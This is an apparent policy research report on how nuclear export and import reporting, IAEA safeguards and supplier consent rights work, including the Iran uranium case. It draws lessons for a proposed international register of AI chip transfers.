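An annex to the IAEA's 2016 guide suggests ways for governments to make matching easier. The most useful is for the recipient to first record the sender's batch name and weight, even if its own measurement differs, and then report the difference as a separate entry. If the sender declares 1,000 kilograms and the recipient measures 999, the recipient records a receipt of 1,000 and a difference of minus 1. The two transfer entries match automatically, and the missing kilogram stays on record for someone to investigate.

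The annex also recommends that each government appoint a single contact for problems with matching reports, with deputies and a shared email address that stays the same when staff change. National authorities should train the companies that report to them and use software to check domestic transfers before sending reports to the IAEA. Countries that often trade with each other should discuss their reports directly and could agree to exchange advance notices. Gilligan and colleagues go further and suggest bilateral agreements under which the recipient promptly confirms each delivery.

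At the workshop, national officials in turn asked the IAEA for a clearer definition of a good report and for more detail about what was wrong with each unmatched transfer. An official who is told only that a shipment has no matching report has to search for the cause, which might be a wrong date, weight or batch name.

Chips would avoid some of these problems, since two separately numbered chips cannot merge into one. But a factory may ship loose chips to a company that builds them into servers, and a data center may then record only the servers' serial numbers. A chip register would need to link each chip's serial number to its server's, or its software would fail for much the same reason the IAEA's does when a plant renames a batch.

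### Lost cargo and recipients outside safeguards

Governments must report some events without waiting for the monthly report. Paragraph 97 requires a special report if something unusual during an international transfer, including a significant delay, leads a government to believe that it has lost, or may have lost, material. In the example, South Korea would still be responsible for the fuel if the ship vanished on 20 June, so it would presumably have to report the loss. INFCIRC/153 requires special reports "without delay", and the IAEA's guide sets a limit of 72 hours from the discovery.

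A special report on missing material should estimate how much is missing, explain what happened and describe what the government has done to prevent it from happening again. A broken IAEA seal can also require a special report, even if nobody has stolen anything, because the agency can no longer be sure that the contents are unchanged. The government should say when and where the seal broke, and may put its own seal on the container until inspectors arrive.

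Radioactive material is vulnerable to theft during transport. The IAEA's trafficking database recorded 730 thefts and attempted thefts between 1993 and 2025, almost 55% of them during transport, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport*. In more than 59% of those transport cases, the material is still missing. These figures include many kinds of radioactive sources, so they do not show how often thieves take reactor fuel or other material that a government would have to announce under INFCIRC/153.

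Paragraph 94 covers recipients that will not place the material under IAEA safeguards. The importing government may then have no duty to send the agency a notice or an inventory change report, so the exporting government must arrange for the recipient to confirm the transfer to the IAEA within three months of taking responsibility for the material.

This confirmation completes the exporter's accounts but does little else. It comes from a government whose use of the material the IAEA will not check, and INFCIRC/153 does not require a second confirmation a year later. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids the problem for Schedule 1 chemicals by banning their export to non-members. An agreement on AI chips could adopt either rule, but under the nuclear rule its register would record that chips had left the system but not where they went next.

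### Uranium and thorium at an earlier stage

Safeguards do not apply to mining or ore processing, and they apply in full only once uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. Between these stages, companies trade large quantities of uranium ore concentrate, the product of uranium mills. Paragraph 34 sets lighter reporting rules for this material.

Under paragraph 34(a) of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's template for comprehensive safeguards agreements, a government that exports uranium or thorium not yet pure enough for fuel fabrication or enrichment to a non-nuclear-weapon state must tell the IAEA the quantity, composition and destination. Under paragraph 34(b), an importing government must report the quantity and composition. Neither has to report material specifically for non-nuclear purposes, such as colouring glass or glazing ceramics. States with an Additional Protocol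 must report these non-nuclear transfers too if they exceed 10 tonnes of uranium or 20 tonnes of thorium.

Neither the exporting nor the importing government has to give advance notice. In its guide, the IAEA asks for a summary at least once a year, but it prefers monthly figures from countries that trade often and quarterly figures from others. It still compares the two governments' reports and looks for gaps.

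The rules are lighter for this material because it would need further processing, and then either enrichment or time in a reactor, before anyone could use it in a bomb. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA must concentrate its checks on material from which someone could readily make a weapon and minimize checks on other material. If the agency learns several months late that a barrel of concentrate was diverted, it may still have time to respond.

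The boundary causes some confusion because a few mills make concentrate pure enough for the full rules. The exporter may file this material under paragraph 34(a) while the importer enters it in its nuclear accounts, which produces one of the failed matches described earlier. The IAEA asks both governments to use the same classification and will visit a site to help them decide which one applies.

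### How the United States applies the rules

The United States is a nuclear-weapon state and has its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA, which covers civilian facilities that the US government has declared eligible. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear companies, turns the agreement's reporting duties into domestic law. Section 75.43 of its regulations, reproduced in the NRC's *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, requires companies to notify the NRC in writing before certain transfers.

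This section requires a company to announce exports of more than one effective kilogram to a non-nuclear-weapon state, but not exports to nuclear-weapon states such as France or the United Kingdom. For imports, the duty covers only material that was under IAEA safeguards in the exporting country immediately before it left. Companies must give as much information as they have, which allows for importers who may not know exactly what a foreign plant has packed.

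The NRC also requires notice of some shipments within the United States. If a company sends material to a site that is not on the list of eligible facilities, the material leaves the part of the industry that the IAEA may inspect. For an inspector, this resembles an export, even though the material stays in the country. The company must give notice of all such shipments except small samples.

The regulation shows its age. A footnote in the version the NRC posted in 2018 still names the Soviet Union among the nuclear-weapon states.

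Reports after a transfer have a much lower threshold than advance notifications. Under the NRC's *Nuclear material transaction reports*, US companies must report every transfer or receipt of one gram or more of plutonium or of the uranium isotopes 233 and 235. One effective kilogram of plutonium is one kilogram, so the threshold for reporting a plutonium transfer is a thousandth of the threshold for announcing it in advance.

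The NRC sends the IAEA the notices and reports under rules in force in August 2026, published in the eCFR's *Information for Facilities, Locations, and Nuclear Material Outside Facilities*. A company can ask the NRC not to send particularly sensitive information. If the NRC agrees, it keeps the document at a place where the IAEA can read it without holding a copy. Chip companies that worry about revealing their customers might accept a similar arrangement.

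The NRC uses the IAEA's comparison of American and foreign reports as one way to check that companies are obeying their licences, according to Department of Energy slides on import and export reporting (2016). If an exporter shipped more than its licence allowed and understated the quantity to the NRC, the importing country's report might reveal the true amount.

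## How did voluntary reporting of nuclear exports begin, and who joined?

The reporting duties in INFCIRC/153 apply to states with comprehensive safeguards agreements, and in the early 1970s several of the biggest nuclear exporters had no such agreement. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires these agreements only of countries without nuclear weapons, so it did not oblige the United States, the Soviet Union or the United Kingdom to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) when they sold uranium abroad.

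For many sales, therefore, only one of the two countries had to report to the IAEA. Iran's safeguards agreement, for example, entered into force in May 1974 and required Iran to report any reactor fuel it bought from an American company, but the US government did not have to report the sale. The IAEA had no US report to check Iran's against, and if Iran kept a delivery secret, the agency had no record of it at all.

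### Five governments write to the IAEA

On 10 July 1974 the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States each wrote to tell the IAEA that they had decided to provide information on their nuclear exports and imports from then on, "in the interest of assisting the Agency in its safeguards activities" (IAEA, *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material*, INFCIRC/207, 1974). The three governments presented this as their own decision and accepted no duty that the IAEA could enforce.

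France made the same offer in February 1984 and China in November 1991. It took 17 years for all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT to volunteer. France and China did not join the NPT itself until 1992.

The IAEA's summary of the earlier letters gives no quantities or deadlines, but *Notification to the Agency of Exports and Imports of Nuclear Material* (1991) reproduces China's letter in full. China said it would notify the IAEA of exports of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material for peaceful purposes to any non-nuclear-weapon state, normally at least ten days before shipment. It would name the organization preparing the material, the buyer and, if possible, the expected quantity and composition. If a second country would process the material and send it to a third, China would also name the final recipient. Promptly after each shipment, it would confirm the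 date and the actual quantity.

China also promised to report imports of more than one effective kilogram as soon as possible after they arrived, if the material had been under IAEA safeguards in the country that sold it.

These terms combine an advance notification with an after-the-fact report, but they leave out smaller shipments and sales to other nuclear-weapon states.

The suppliers reported their exports voluntarily, but the NPT forbids members to export nuclear material or specialized nuclear equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards will apply. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974) records that eight governments, including the three that had written in July, sent the agency a separate set of letters about this commitment on 22 August 1974.

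### Iraq's purchases and the scheme of 1993

After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapon programme for years, partly in buildings next to ones they regularly inspected. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but much of what it imported for the programme was equipment, which INFCIRC/153 does not require anyone to report. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) lists imports of high-voltage power supplies, uranium-processing equipment, and parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium.

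In the year before the war, some governments were tracking and intercepting Iraq's attempts to buy centrifuge equipment, but they did not give the IAEA evidence of undeclared sites. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the governments' information might not have identified any locations for inspectors to visit.

In January 1992 the IAEA's staff proposed a much wider system. States would report their exports and imports of nuclear material, including early-stage uranium that was exempt from the full rules. They would do the same for listed equipment and non-nuclear material. The IAEA would compare the exporter's and importer's reports of each equipment sale, and inspectors would check that the equipment had arrived and that the buyer was using it as declared.

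Over the following year, member states cut this down. Canada doubted that inspecting equipment would be effective or worth the cost. Russia also opposed physical checks on equipment, but thought wider reporting would "unquestionably" help to uncover secret activities. Japan said the equipment measures would require significant changes to national laws, and India expected difficulty collecting information from private manufacturers. France, unusually, supported checking equipment during routine inspections.

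In early 1993, the IAEA's Board of Governors accepted a voluntary reporting scheme. It covered exports and imports of nuclear material, but only exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material. The IAEA could ask a government to explain an inconsistency in its reports, but it gained no new right to inspect.

The IAEA's staff wanted the name "universal reporting system", but China, Mexico and Algeria objected that this misrepresented a voluntary arrangement, and the Board settled on "reporting scheme".

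Members also disagreed about which equipment to list. The United States suggested using the list of an exporters' club, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which several exporting states had formed after India exploded a nuclear device in 1974. Mexico complained that this would endorse the guidelines of a small group of countries without regard for importers. The Board adopted the Suppliers Group's list "for reasons of convenience only" and required its own approval for any changes. The United States had wanted changes to take effect automatically if nobody objected within six months. The Board's rule gave importers a say, but the list could fall behind the technology whenever members disagreed. This would be a more serious problem for AI chips, because manufacturers release new models every year or two.

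The major suppliers seem to have supported the scheme. Britain, France and the United States had agreed in 1992 to report their trade in nuclear material. Before the Board's decision, the Director General said most major supplier states were willing to provide "significant elements" of the information. Rosenthal and colleagues do not list the states that later reported or estimate how much information those states left out.

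Even the IAEA would have struggled to work out how complete the reports on equipment were, because the Board had dropped import reports. This saved importing countries some paperwork but left the agency with nothing to compare a supplier's declaration against.

The IAEA was also unprepared for the information it did get. In *End User Needs for Enhanced IAEA Safeguards Information Management Capabilities* (1994), a report from four US national laboratories, Badalamente, Anzelon and colleagues expected the wider reporting and the IAEA's own research to produce far more data than the agency was used to handling. They rated the ability to store and retrieve export and import reports as an immediate need, but thought software to help analyse them could wait more than a year.

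### The Additional Protocol makes some reports compulsory

In May 1997 the IAEA Board approved the *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1997), the template for Additional Protocols. Article 2.a.(ix) made the equipment part of the 1993 scheme a legal duty for states that accept the protocol. For each export of an item listed in Annex II, the exporting government must report the item's identity, quantity, date of export and intended place of use in the receiving country.

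Annex II lists the items the Board adopted for voluntary reporting in 1993, including centrifuge rotor tubes and other goods designed or prepared especially for nuclear use. It leaves out dual-use goods, which also have non-nuclear uses. The United States had wanted states to report these too, but the idea was dropped before the first draft of the protocol reached the Board in 1996.

Governments send the reports within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so if a company exports a centrifuge part on 1 January, the IAEA may not learn of it until 30 May.

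The importing government has to confirm a delivery only if the IAEA asks, and it then has 60 days to reply. In the United States, BIS sends a firm written notice when the IAEA makes a request, and the firm must provide the details within 30 days of that notice, according to BIS's *Reporting requirements*. The IAEA can ask only about exports that another government has reported, so it can't ask the importer to confirm a sale that the exporter omitted.

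Confirmation can lead to an inspection. If something in the reports looks inconsistent, the IAEA can ask to visit the location the importer named, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. But it must first give the government a chance to explain, unless delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. It also may not check such reports "mechanistically or systematically".

The nuclear-weapon states could choose which measures to accept. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, the United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those relevant to their dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states. The British protocol (UK government, 2024) also limits some uranium reporting to trade with non-nuclear-weapon states. The European Union's *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other members requires reports of listed equipment only when it leaves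 the Community, so a sale from Germany to Italy does not have to be reported.

By March 2009, 90 NPT members had a protocol in force, including all five nuclear-weapon states, and another 36 had signed one or obtained the Board's approval. Six non-nuclear-weapon states with more than one nuclear facility still had none in force: Algeria, Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico. Israel and Pakistan, which are outside the NPT, had taken no action. More states have joined since.

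If a country with a full protocol sells listed equipment to a country without one, the IAEA still learns about the sale, though it cannot require the buyer to confirm it. An advantage of putting the main duty on suppliers is that a buyer cannot avoid the exporter's reports by declining a full protocol.

### The uranium China sent to Iran in 1991

In 1991 Iran imported 1,800 kilograms of natural uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. The shipment included 1,000 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the form of uranium that centrifuges enrich. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) does not name the supplier. A State Department official cited by Arms Control Today and an unnamed source in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Failed in Nuclear Reporting* both identified it as China.

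The IAEA published two reports with almost identical titles in June and August 2003. Together they give this sequence:

| Date | What each side disclosed |
|---|---|
| 1991 | Iran receives the uranium and does not report it |
| Shortly before or during February 2003 | The supplier confirms the sale, after repeated enquiries from the IAEA |
| 21–22 February 2003 | Iran acknowledges the import during a visit by the IAEA's Director General |
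| 26 February 2003 | Iran confirms it in writing and says it had no duty to report so little |
| 15 April 2003 | Iran files the inventory change report for the import |
| 5 May 2003 | Iran provides preliminary design information on the laboratory that stored most of the material |
| By 26 August 2003 | Iran files reports on how it processed and used the uranium |

Iran argued that it did not have to report the import because the shipment was below one effective kilogram. The IAEA answered that this threshold applies only to advance notifications, and that an importer must include any quantity of such material in its accounting reports. Bunn, a Harvard researcher quoted by the environmental group Bellona, said Iran "seems to have consciously stepped out" of its safeguards agreement. Whether or not Iran honestly misread the rule, a chip agreement with a similar threshold should state plainly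 that smaller transfers still need a report afterwards.

China's position was different, because it had no comprehensive agreement and was not yet in the NPT. Its voluntary promise would not have helped either. The letter is dated 15 November 1991, so the uranium may have left before China made the offer. More importantly, the shipment was less than a fifth of the 10 tonnes of natural uranium that make one effective kilogram, so China could have kept every promise in its letter without mentioning the sale.

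The IAEA does not say how it first learned of the transfer, when it began asking, or whether China, the supplier, had reported anything in 1991. The agency probably would not have needed repeated enquiries if it already had a clear report. The sale took place before the 1993 scheme, and Rosenthal and colleagues do not mention any request for suppliers to report earlier transactions.

By the time Iran admitted the import, the IAEA could no longer simply weigh the cargo and compare it with an invoice, because Iran had turned most of the uranium tetrafluoride into metal and used some of the uranium dioxide in experiments. Iran had also disposed of some waste where inspectors could not verify it. In its August report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the IAEA expected the checks to be "difficult and time consuming", because some of the experiments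 were years old and Iran had mixed some of the uranium with other material.

IAEA inspectors also found 1.9 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride missing from two small cylinders. Iran suggested it had leaked through faulty valves and perhaps evaporated in the summer heat. The inspectors were still examining the cylinders in September 2003. A report from the supplier in 1991 would have let them look for the uranium while it was still in its original containers.

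Still, the supplier's confirmation of the sale in 2003 led Iran to admit the import, which it had concealed for more than 11 years. Because the information came from another government, Iran could not prevent the IAEA from getting it.

### What a few chip suppliers could report

Because so few companies supply AI chips, the governments that control their exports could start reporting by letter, as three nuclear suppliers did in 1974. They would not need to wait for every buyer to join a treaty. The reports would list how many chips each customer received in its first purchase.

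But a small share of the market can still contain many chips. Suppose manufacturers sell 10 million AI chips in a year and the suppliers of 95% of them report every sale. The other 500,000 chips would be enough for two fleets the size of Colossus in June 2025. Buyers with something to hide would probably get a disproportionate share of those chips, since they would prefer suppliers that did not report.

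Supply can also become less concentrated. The United States once supplied about 70% of the world's nuclear reactors, but even during the Cold War buyers could turn to the Soviet Union, France, West Germany, Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom. A country may learn to make what it used to import. Iraq properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it bought from Niger and Portugal, then used more than 100 tonnes that it had produced itself in its secret programme. Perfect export reports would not have revealed that uranium, just as they would miss chips that a country made for itself.

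Governments can also report only the exports they know about. Iran told the IAEA that it had obtained some of its early centrifuge components through foreign intermediaries. If a smuggler deceives the exporting government, even an honest report will be wrong. Like US export records, these reports would miss later resales.

The nuclear-weapon states volunteered information mainly about their sales to countries without nuclear weapons, because the IAEA was trying to find out whether those countries were building bombs. This further limit matters more for AI, where the suppliers are among the countries an agreement would most need to monitor. If the United States reported every chip it exported, China would still not know how many chips American companies had installed at home. An agreement between them would need to require both governments to report domestic deliveries as well.

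## When must a supplier consent to a transfer, not merely hear of it?

Many nuclear exporters sell only to governments that promise to ask their permission before passing the goods on, and in some cases before processing them. Under this requirement, called prior consent, the goods must stay where they are if the supplier refuses or does not answer. Exporters require it because reporting an export to the IAEA gives them no control over where the buyer sends the goods next.

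Suppliers have added consent rights on top of IAEA safeguards, through shared guidelines and agreements with individual buyers. The IAEA does not run this system. *Australia's network of nuclear cooperation agreements*, a page by Australia's foreign ministry, explains that IAEA safeguards generally take no account of where material came from.

### Retransfer rules in the Nuclear Suppliers Group

The 48 governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group apply common conditions to exports on a "trigger list" of nuclear material, reactors and specialized equipment. Under the group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a supplier should export these items only if the buyer promises that any later recipient will give the same assurances the buyer gave. The buyer does not have to ask the supplier about each resale.

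A buyer needs the supplier's consent before it retransfers the most dangerous items: heavy water, material usable in weapons, and plants or technology for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy water production. (Reprocessing separates plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel.) The rule also covers plants of the same type that the buyer derives from the supplier's, so a country cannot copy an enrichment plant and sell the copy without consent.

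For the rest of the trigger list, whether the buyer needs the supplier's consent depends on the buyer's own export policy. Suppose a country imports pumps for a reactor and later wants to resell them. If its policy is to sell nuclear goods to non-nuclear-weapon states only when they have comprehensive safeguards, repeating the assurances is enough. Otherwise, it must get the original supplier's consent. This condition is newer than the others and does not appear in the version of the guidelines reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1992).

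The group has also replaced one consent right with a near-ban. In 1992, a country that bought an enrichment plant needed the supplier's consent to enrich uranium above 20%. The group now asks suppliers to seek a legally binding promise that the buyer will never use the plant to enrich uranium above that level.

The guidelines are nonbinding, as the Arms Control Association (2026), a US research and advocacy group, points out. A supplier that wants an enforceable right has to write it into an agreement with the buyer's government.

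### Consent in US nuclear cooperation agreements

The United States requires consent through "123 agreements", named after Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. American companies may not export reactors or reactor fuel to a country without one. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for the US Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), lists nine conditions that an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must meet unless the President grants an exemption. Among other things, the buyer needs US consent before it retransfers nuclear material, enriches or reprocesses it, or stores plutonium or highly enriched uranium that the United States has supplied.

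These rights can cover material that the United States never sold. If a country buys an American reactor under a 123 agreement and fuels it with uranium from Kazakhstan, the country needs US approval to separate the plutonium that forms in the fuel, because the United States supplied the reactor.

Control over retransfer alone would miss this risk. Used fuel can stay in the same country, even at the same site, while an operator extracts plutonium from it. A register of shipments between countries would show no change, although the material would be much closer to being usable in a weapon.

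The United States may also demand back its nuclear material and equipment, and any plutonium or enriched uranium produced from them, if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement, though a government that had just tested a bomb might well refuse.

Even under a 123 agreement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license each export, and its criteria include many of the same consent rights. A buyer with a standard agreement needs a further agreement to enrich or reprocess American material, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance*, though it remains free to get enrichment or reprocessing technology from someone else.

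A supplier's control therefore depends on its bargaining position and on what else it wants from the buyer. Talks between the United States and Saudi Arabia stalled for years because the Saudis would not give up enrichment and reprocessing or adopt an Additional Protocol. The agreement that the Trump administration sent to Congress in August 2026 drops both demands and includes a path to enriching uranium up to 20%, possibly with American technology. The Arms Control Association, which opposes the deal, thinks the administration also wanted to secure business for American companies. Saudi Arabia had other options because it had sought bids for its first two power reactors from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean firms.

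### How Australia keeps track of its uranium

Australia's nuclear cooperation partners must get its consent before they transfer its uranium to a third party, enrich it to 20% or more, or reprocess it, according to *Australia's Uranium Export Policies* by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO). Australia has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements, covering 43 countries and Taiwan, and ASNO keeps the nuclear material accounts.

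Uranium sold on these terms carries an Australian "obligation", a legal label that stays with it through each stage of processing. Plutonium produced from the uranium carries the label too.

ASNO's *Bilateral Safeguards*, a chapter of its reporting on 2020, shows how this works in practice. When a shipment of uranium ore concentrate leaves Australia, ASNO records its weight and notifies the authority in the receiving country, which confirms that it arrived. Partners then send yearly reports on all Australian-obligated material they hold, along with paperwork for transfers and any requests for consent. ASNO calculates how much uranium should have been lost in processing or used in reactors, and how much plutonium should have formed, and compares the results with the reports. It also notifies the IAEA of each export, so the agency can match the export with the buyer's report.

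At the end of 2020, ASNO's records listed about 225,000 tonnes of material abroad. More than 60% was depleted uranium, which is left over from enrichment. Only 1.5 tonnes was separated plutonium, all of it in the European Union and Japan, but that would be enough for nearly 190 bombs at 8 kilograms each.

ASNO concluded that all of the material was accounted for and that none had gone to non-peaceful uses. This conclusion depends heavily on the partners' reports. ASNO normally visits its counterparts to reconcile their records, but the pandemic prevented this in 2020.

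Once a plant mixes Australian and Canadian uranium, nobody can tell which atoms came from where, so the accounts track quantities instead. The UK government's *Importing and exporting nuclear-related items and the role of Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (2024) sets out the method British operators use. If a plant blends 600 kilograms of natural uranium under an Australian obligation with 400 kilograms under a Canadian one, 60% of the product falls under the Australian obligation and 40% under the Canadian. If the plant loses 10 kilograms in processing, it deducts 6 from the Australian account and 4 from the Canadian. For enriched uranium, it calculates the shares from the mass of the fissile isotopes.

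Uranium can also be subject to obligations under two agreements at once. In the British system, code S marks material under the agreement with Australia, and code A marks material under the agreement with the United States. Australian uranium enriched in the United States gets its own code, T, because it falls under both. A British company that wants to send T material to a third country may need consent from both governments.

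Owners can sometimes swap obligations without moving any uranium. Suppose a company has Australian-obligated uranium in Britain and an equivalent batch of Canadian-obligated uranium in France, but needs each batch in the other country. If the authorities approve, it can swap the obligations on the two batches and avoid two shipments. The swap changes the governments' records of who has rights over the uranium, but not the IAEA's record of where it is.

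A chip agreement would also need to keep these two kinds of record separate, but it would not need the calculations that blending requires. Each chip has a serial number, so a register could list the governments whose consent the owner needs to transfer it. There might be several, since an American company may design a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes with memory from a South Korean firm, and each government could claim a right of consent.

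Obligations also depend on which territories an agreement treats as one. Until the end of 2020, a single Australian agreement with Euratom covered both Britain and the EU, and ASNO treated movements between them as internal. After Brexit, ASNO began listing these movements as transfers. If a chip agreement treated the EU as one territory, a supplier could likewise lose track of chips that moved from Ireland to Poland.

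### Approving a whole class of transfers in advance

Asking permission every time would be slow for a power company that buys fuel every year and has it processed in several countries. A supplier can instead give advance long-term consent, which approves a type of transfer or process once, under agreed conditions. The buyer then only reports what it does.

Australia has done this for reprocessing in Euratom countries and Japan, where it expects the plutonium to go into new reactor fuel. Slides by ASNO (2016) describe how the terms varied at the time:

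| Where | Reprocessing of Australian-obligated material |
|---|---|
| France and the UK | Permitted |
| Japan | Permitted at facilities listed in Japan's fuel cycle programme |
| India | Permitted at facilities described in an arrangement between India and the United States |
| South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | Not permitted |
| Other countries | Only with Australia's prior written consent |

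By using the facilities in the US–India arrangement, Australia spared India from negotiating a second list.

A supplier could give the same kind of consent for retransfers. For example, it might approve all shipments of low-enriched fuel among ten named countries for 20 years and ask only for notice of each one. It could no longer object to a particular shipment, but it could reserve the right to withdraw its approval if a buyer broke the conditions.

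The remaining notices can still be detailed. At least 30 days ahead, the UK government requires exporters of nuclear goods under its cooperation agreements to provide information including the end user and, for nuclear material, the route. It then notifies the receiving government, which confirms the arrival. If the shipment contains Australian-obligated material, the exporter must also supply the final details within five days of dispatch.

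Advance consent still requires an agreement, which takes time to reach. Australia and India concluded theirs in 2014, and it entered into force in 2015. But Australia exported no uranium commercially to India under it, because the two governments had not settled how to track the material, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian think tank. They announced a tracking arrangement only in July 2026, after two years of negotiation. Davenport (2026), in *Australia Clears Path to Export Uranium to India*, adds that an Australian parliamentary committee had recommended withholding exports until India met conditions on safeguards and inspections.

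India is an unusually hard case because it has nuclear weapons and only some of its facilities are under IAEA safeguards. Neither government has explained how the accounting will work, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was worth the wait.

### A ban, a consent right and a notice

The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on retransferring Schedule 1 chemicals, the nuclear consent right and the IAEA's advance notice can each apply when a country wants to send on something it has imported.

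| | Ban on retransfer | Supplier's consent | IAEA notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the goods may go? | Nobody, because the treaty has already ruled it out | The supplier's government, as well as the country holding the goods | The country holding the goods |
| What can the supplier stop? | It has no decision to make, since every retransfer to a third state is illegal | Retransfers, and often enrichment or reprocessing | Nothing |
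| Cost to the recipient's sovereignty | It cannot resell, but all members accept the same limit | Another government has a say over goods it has paid for, sometimes for decades | It must disclose its plans and may receive inspectors |
| Delay | No waiting period, but a third country must buy from the original producer | However long the supplier takes, unless it has consented in advance | Usually two weeks' notice before packing, and the IAEA may not hold up the shipment |

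The ban is the easiest to police, because an inspector who finds a retransfer does not need to check whether anyone approved it. A ban suits substances that countries trade by the gram. But owners of AI chips have ordinary reasons to resell them, such as bankruptcy or an upgrade to newer chips, and a ban would leave working hardware idle or push its owners towards smugglers.

A consent right allows legitimate resale but treats countries unequally, because buyers need permission from suppliers and rarely hold the same right over them. Where both sides export, each can need the other's consent. Australia keeps accounts of the nuclear material it imports under foreign obligations and reports on it every year to the countries concerned.

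All three rules work only if the recipient's government obeys them. A country that secretly ships uranium to a neighbour would break any of them, but the supplier would find out only from records, an inspector or an intelligence agency.

They also cannot stop a country from using imports to free up its own supplies. The Australian Parliament has examined claims that Australian uranium lets customers reserve their domestic uranium for weapons. A country could similarly put American chips in its declared commercial data centers and use domestically made chips for work the United States would have refused to support.

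### Should suppliers have a veto over chips?

Suppose a data center gives 30 days' notice that it will send 20,000 chips to a country outside an agreement. The supplier's government objects but has no right to block the transfer. After 30 days the chips leave, and although the register accurately records the transfer, inspectors may never see them again.

This is the best argument for consent, but it is weaker when the chips go to another member, because the receiving government will report them and inspectors can count them there.

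A supplier can back up a refusal by threatening to stop selling, though it cannot physically keep the chips in place. That threat may work better for chips than for uranium, because an AI company wants the newest chips every year or two. Losing access to the next generation could cost the company more than it would gain from an illicit resale. The threat would be weaker if another supplier offered chips nearly as good.

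Suppliers could also require buyers to get their consent for some uses of chips, as nuclear suppliers do for reprocessing. The nearest equivalent to reprocessing might be connecting chips from several small sites to form a large cluster. But the nuclear model also gives suppliers rights over what reprocessing produces. Applying that rule directly to chips would give the United States a say over every AI model trained on American chips, which few buyers would accept.

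An advantage of requiring only notice is that governments might agree to it. A country that buys thousands of chips for its hospitals and universities can report their movements without letting the US government decide what happens to them. The supplier can also be required to report its own transfers. A supplier veto would not give other members any information about the chips the supplier keeps at home.

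A notice requirement also gives no single state control over transfers. A government with a veto may use it to protect its own companies or to win concessions on something unrelated to AI, or it may waive its objections for a valuable customer. In an agreement between the United States and China, a consent right based on the chips' origin would mostly give the United States control over China's chips. China would have little reason to sign unless it got something comparable in return.

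Specialists have raised similar doubts about nuclear trade. According to the US National Academies, the conditions in 123 agreements have led some to propose relying more on access for inspectors and better monitoring tools.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group's approach to dual-use goods offers a way to combine notice and consent. Chips resemble these goods more than they resemble plutonium, since they have many ordinary uses. In an older text of the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, the provision that suppliers should obtain a right of consent over retransfers applies only to sales to countries that do not follow the guidelines.

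A chip agreement could follow this pattern, requiring notice for transfers between members and consent for transfers to anyone else. A committee of members could decide on the outside transfers, so that no single supplier controls them. This split would reserve the veto for cases where notice is weakest. It would also give countries a reason to join, because members could trade chips with one another without asking permission.

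### US re-export licences

The United States already claims a form of consent over transfers of many AI chips after they leave the country. Suppose a company in Malaysia lawfully buys American chips and wants to resell them to a company in China. If US rules control that type of chip for that destination, the Malaysian company needs a re-export licence from BIS, which can refuse it, even though neither company is American.

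The re-export rule resembles the consent right in a 123 agreement, but its legal basis is different. A government that signs a 123 agreement accepts the US consent right as a condition of nuclear trade. The re-export rule comes from US law. It applies to the company whether or not Malaysia has agreed to it, and the United States can change it without asking Malaysia. The United States enforces the rule mainly through penalties and by cutting off supplies, which work best against companies that do business with Americans.

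Under a treaty, member governments would owe one another notice of transfers and would send it to a body they had all accepted. A licence application goes only to the US government, which does not have to share it with Malaysia, China or an international agency. Nobody needs a licence to move chips between two data centers in Texas.

Consent and notification requirements could exist side by side, as they do in nuclear trade, where a supplier may refuse an export licence for a shipment that would otherwise need only a notice to the IAEA. The United States could therefore join a chip register and still require re-export licences. But licence holders should still have to send the notice, or the register would omit transfers that the United States had approved.

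## What notices of AI chip movements exist or have been drafted?

Governments track AI chips through national export laws, which they wrote to control sales rather than to keep a register. The United States has the most detailed rules, and Malaysia, one of the main destinations for American chips, has begun to add its own. Researchers and members of Congress have drafted others. The rules differ on who reports what, to whom, when and above what size, even when the same agency wrote them.

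### A 25-day notice that works like a licence

The US rule that looks most like the OPCW's 30-day notice is a licence exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). A licence exception lets a company export a controlled item without a licence under certain conditions. NAC covers chips that are not for data centers and have a total processing performance (TPP) below a set limit. It applies when the chips go to Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places.

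Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes the procedure. The exporter files a notice in BIS's online system and waits 25 days. BIS then tells the exporter that it may use the exception and gives it a licence number. A company that wants to ship graphics cards to Shanghai on 1 June must therefore file by 7 May.

Despite its name, NAC is closer to prior consent than to advance notification. If BIS never answers, the exporter has no licence number and presumably cannot ship the graphics cards, whereas a chemical shipment can go ahead without a reply from the OPCW.

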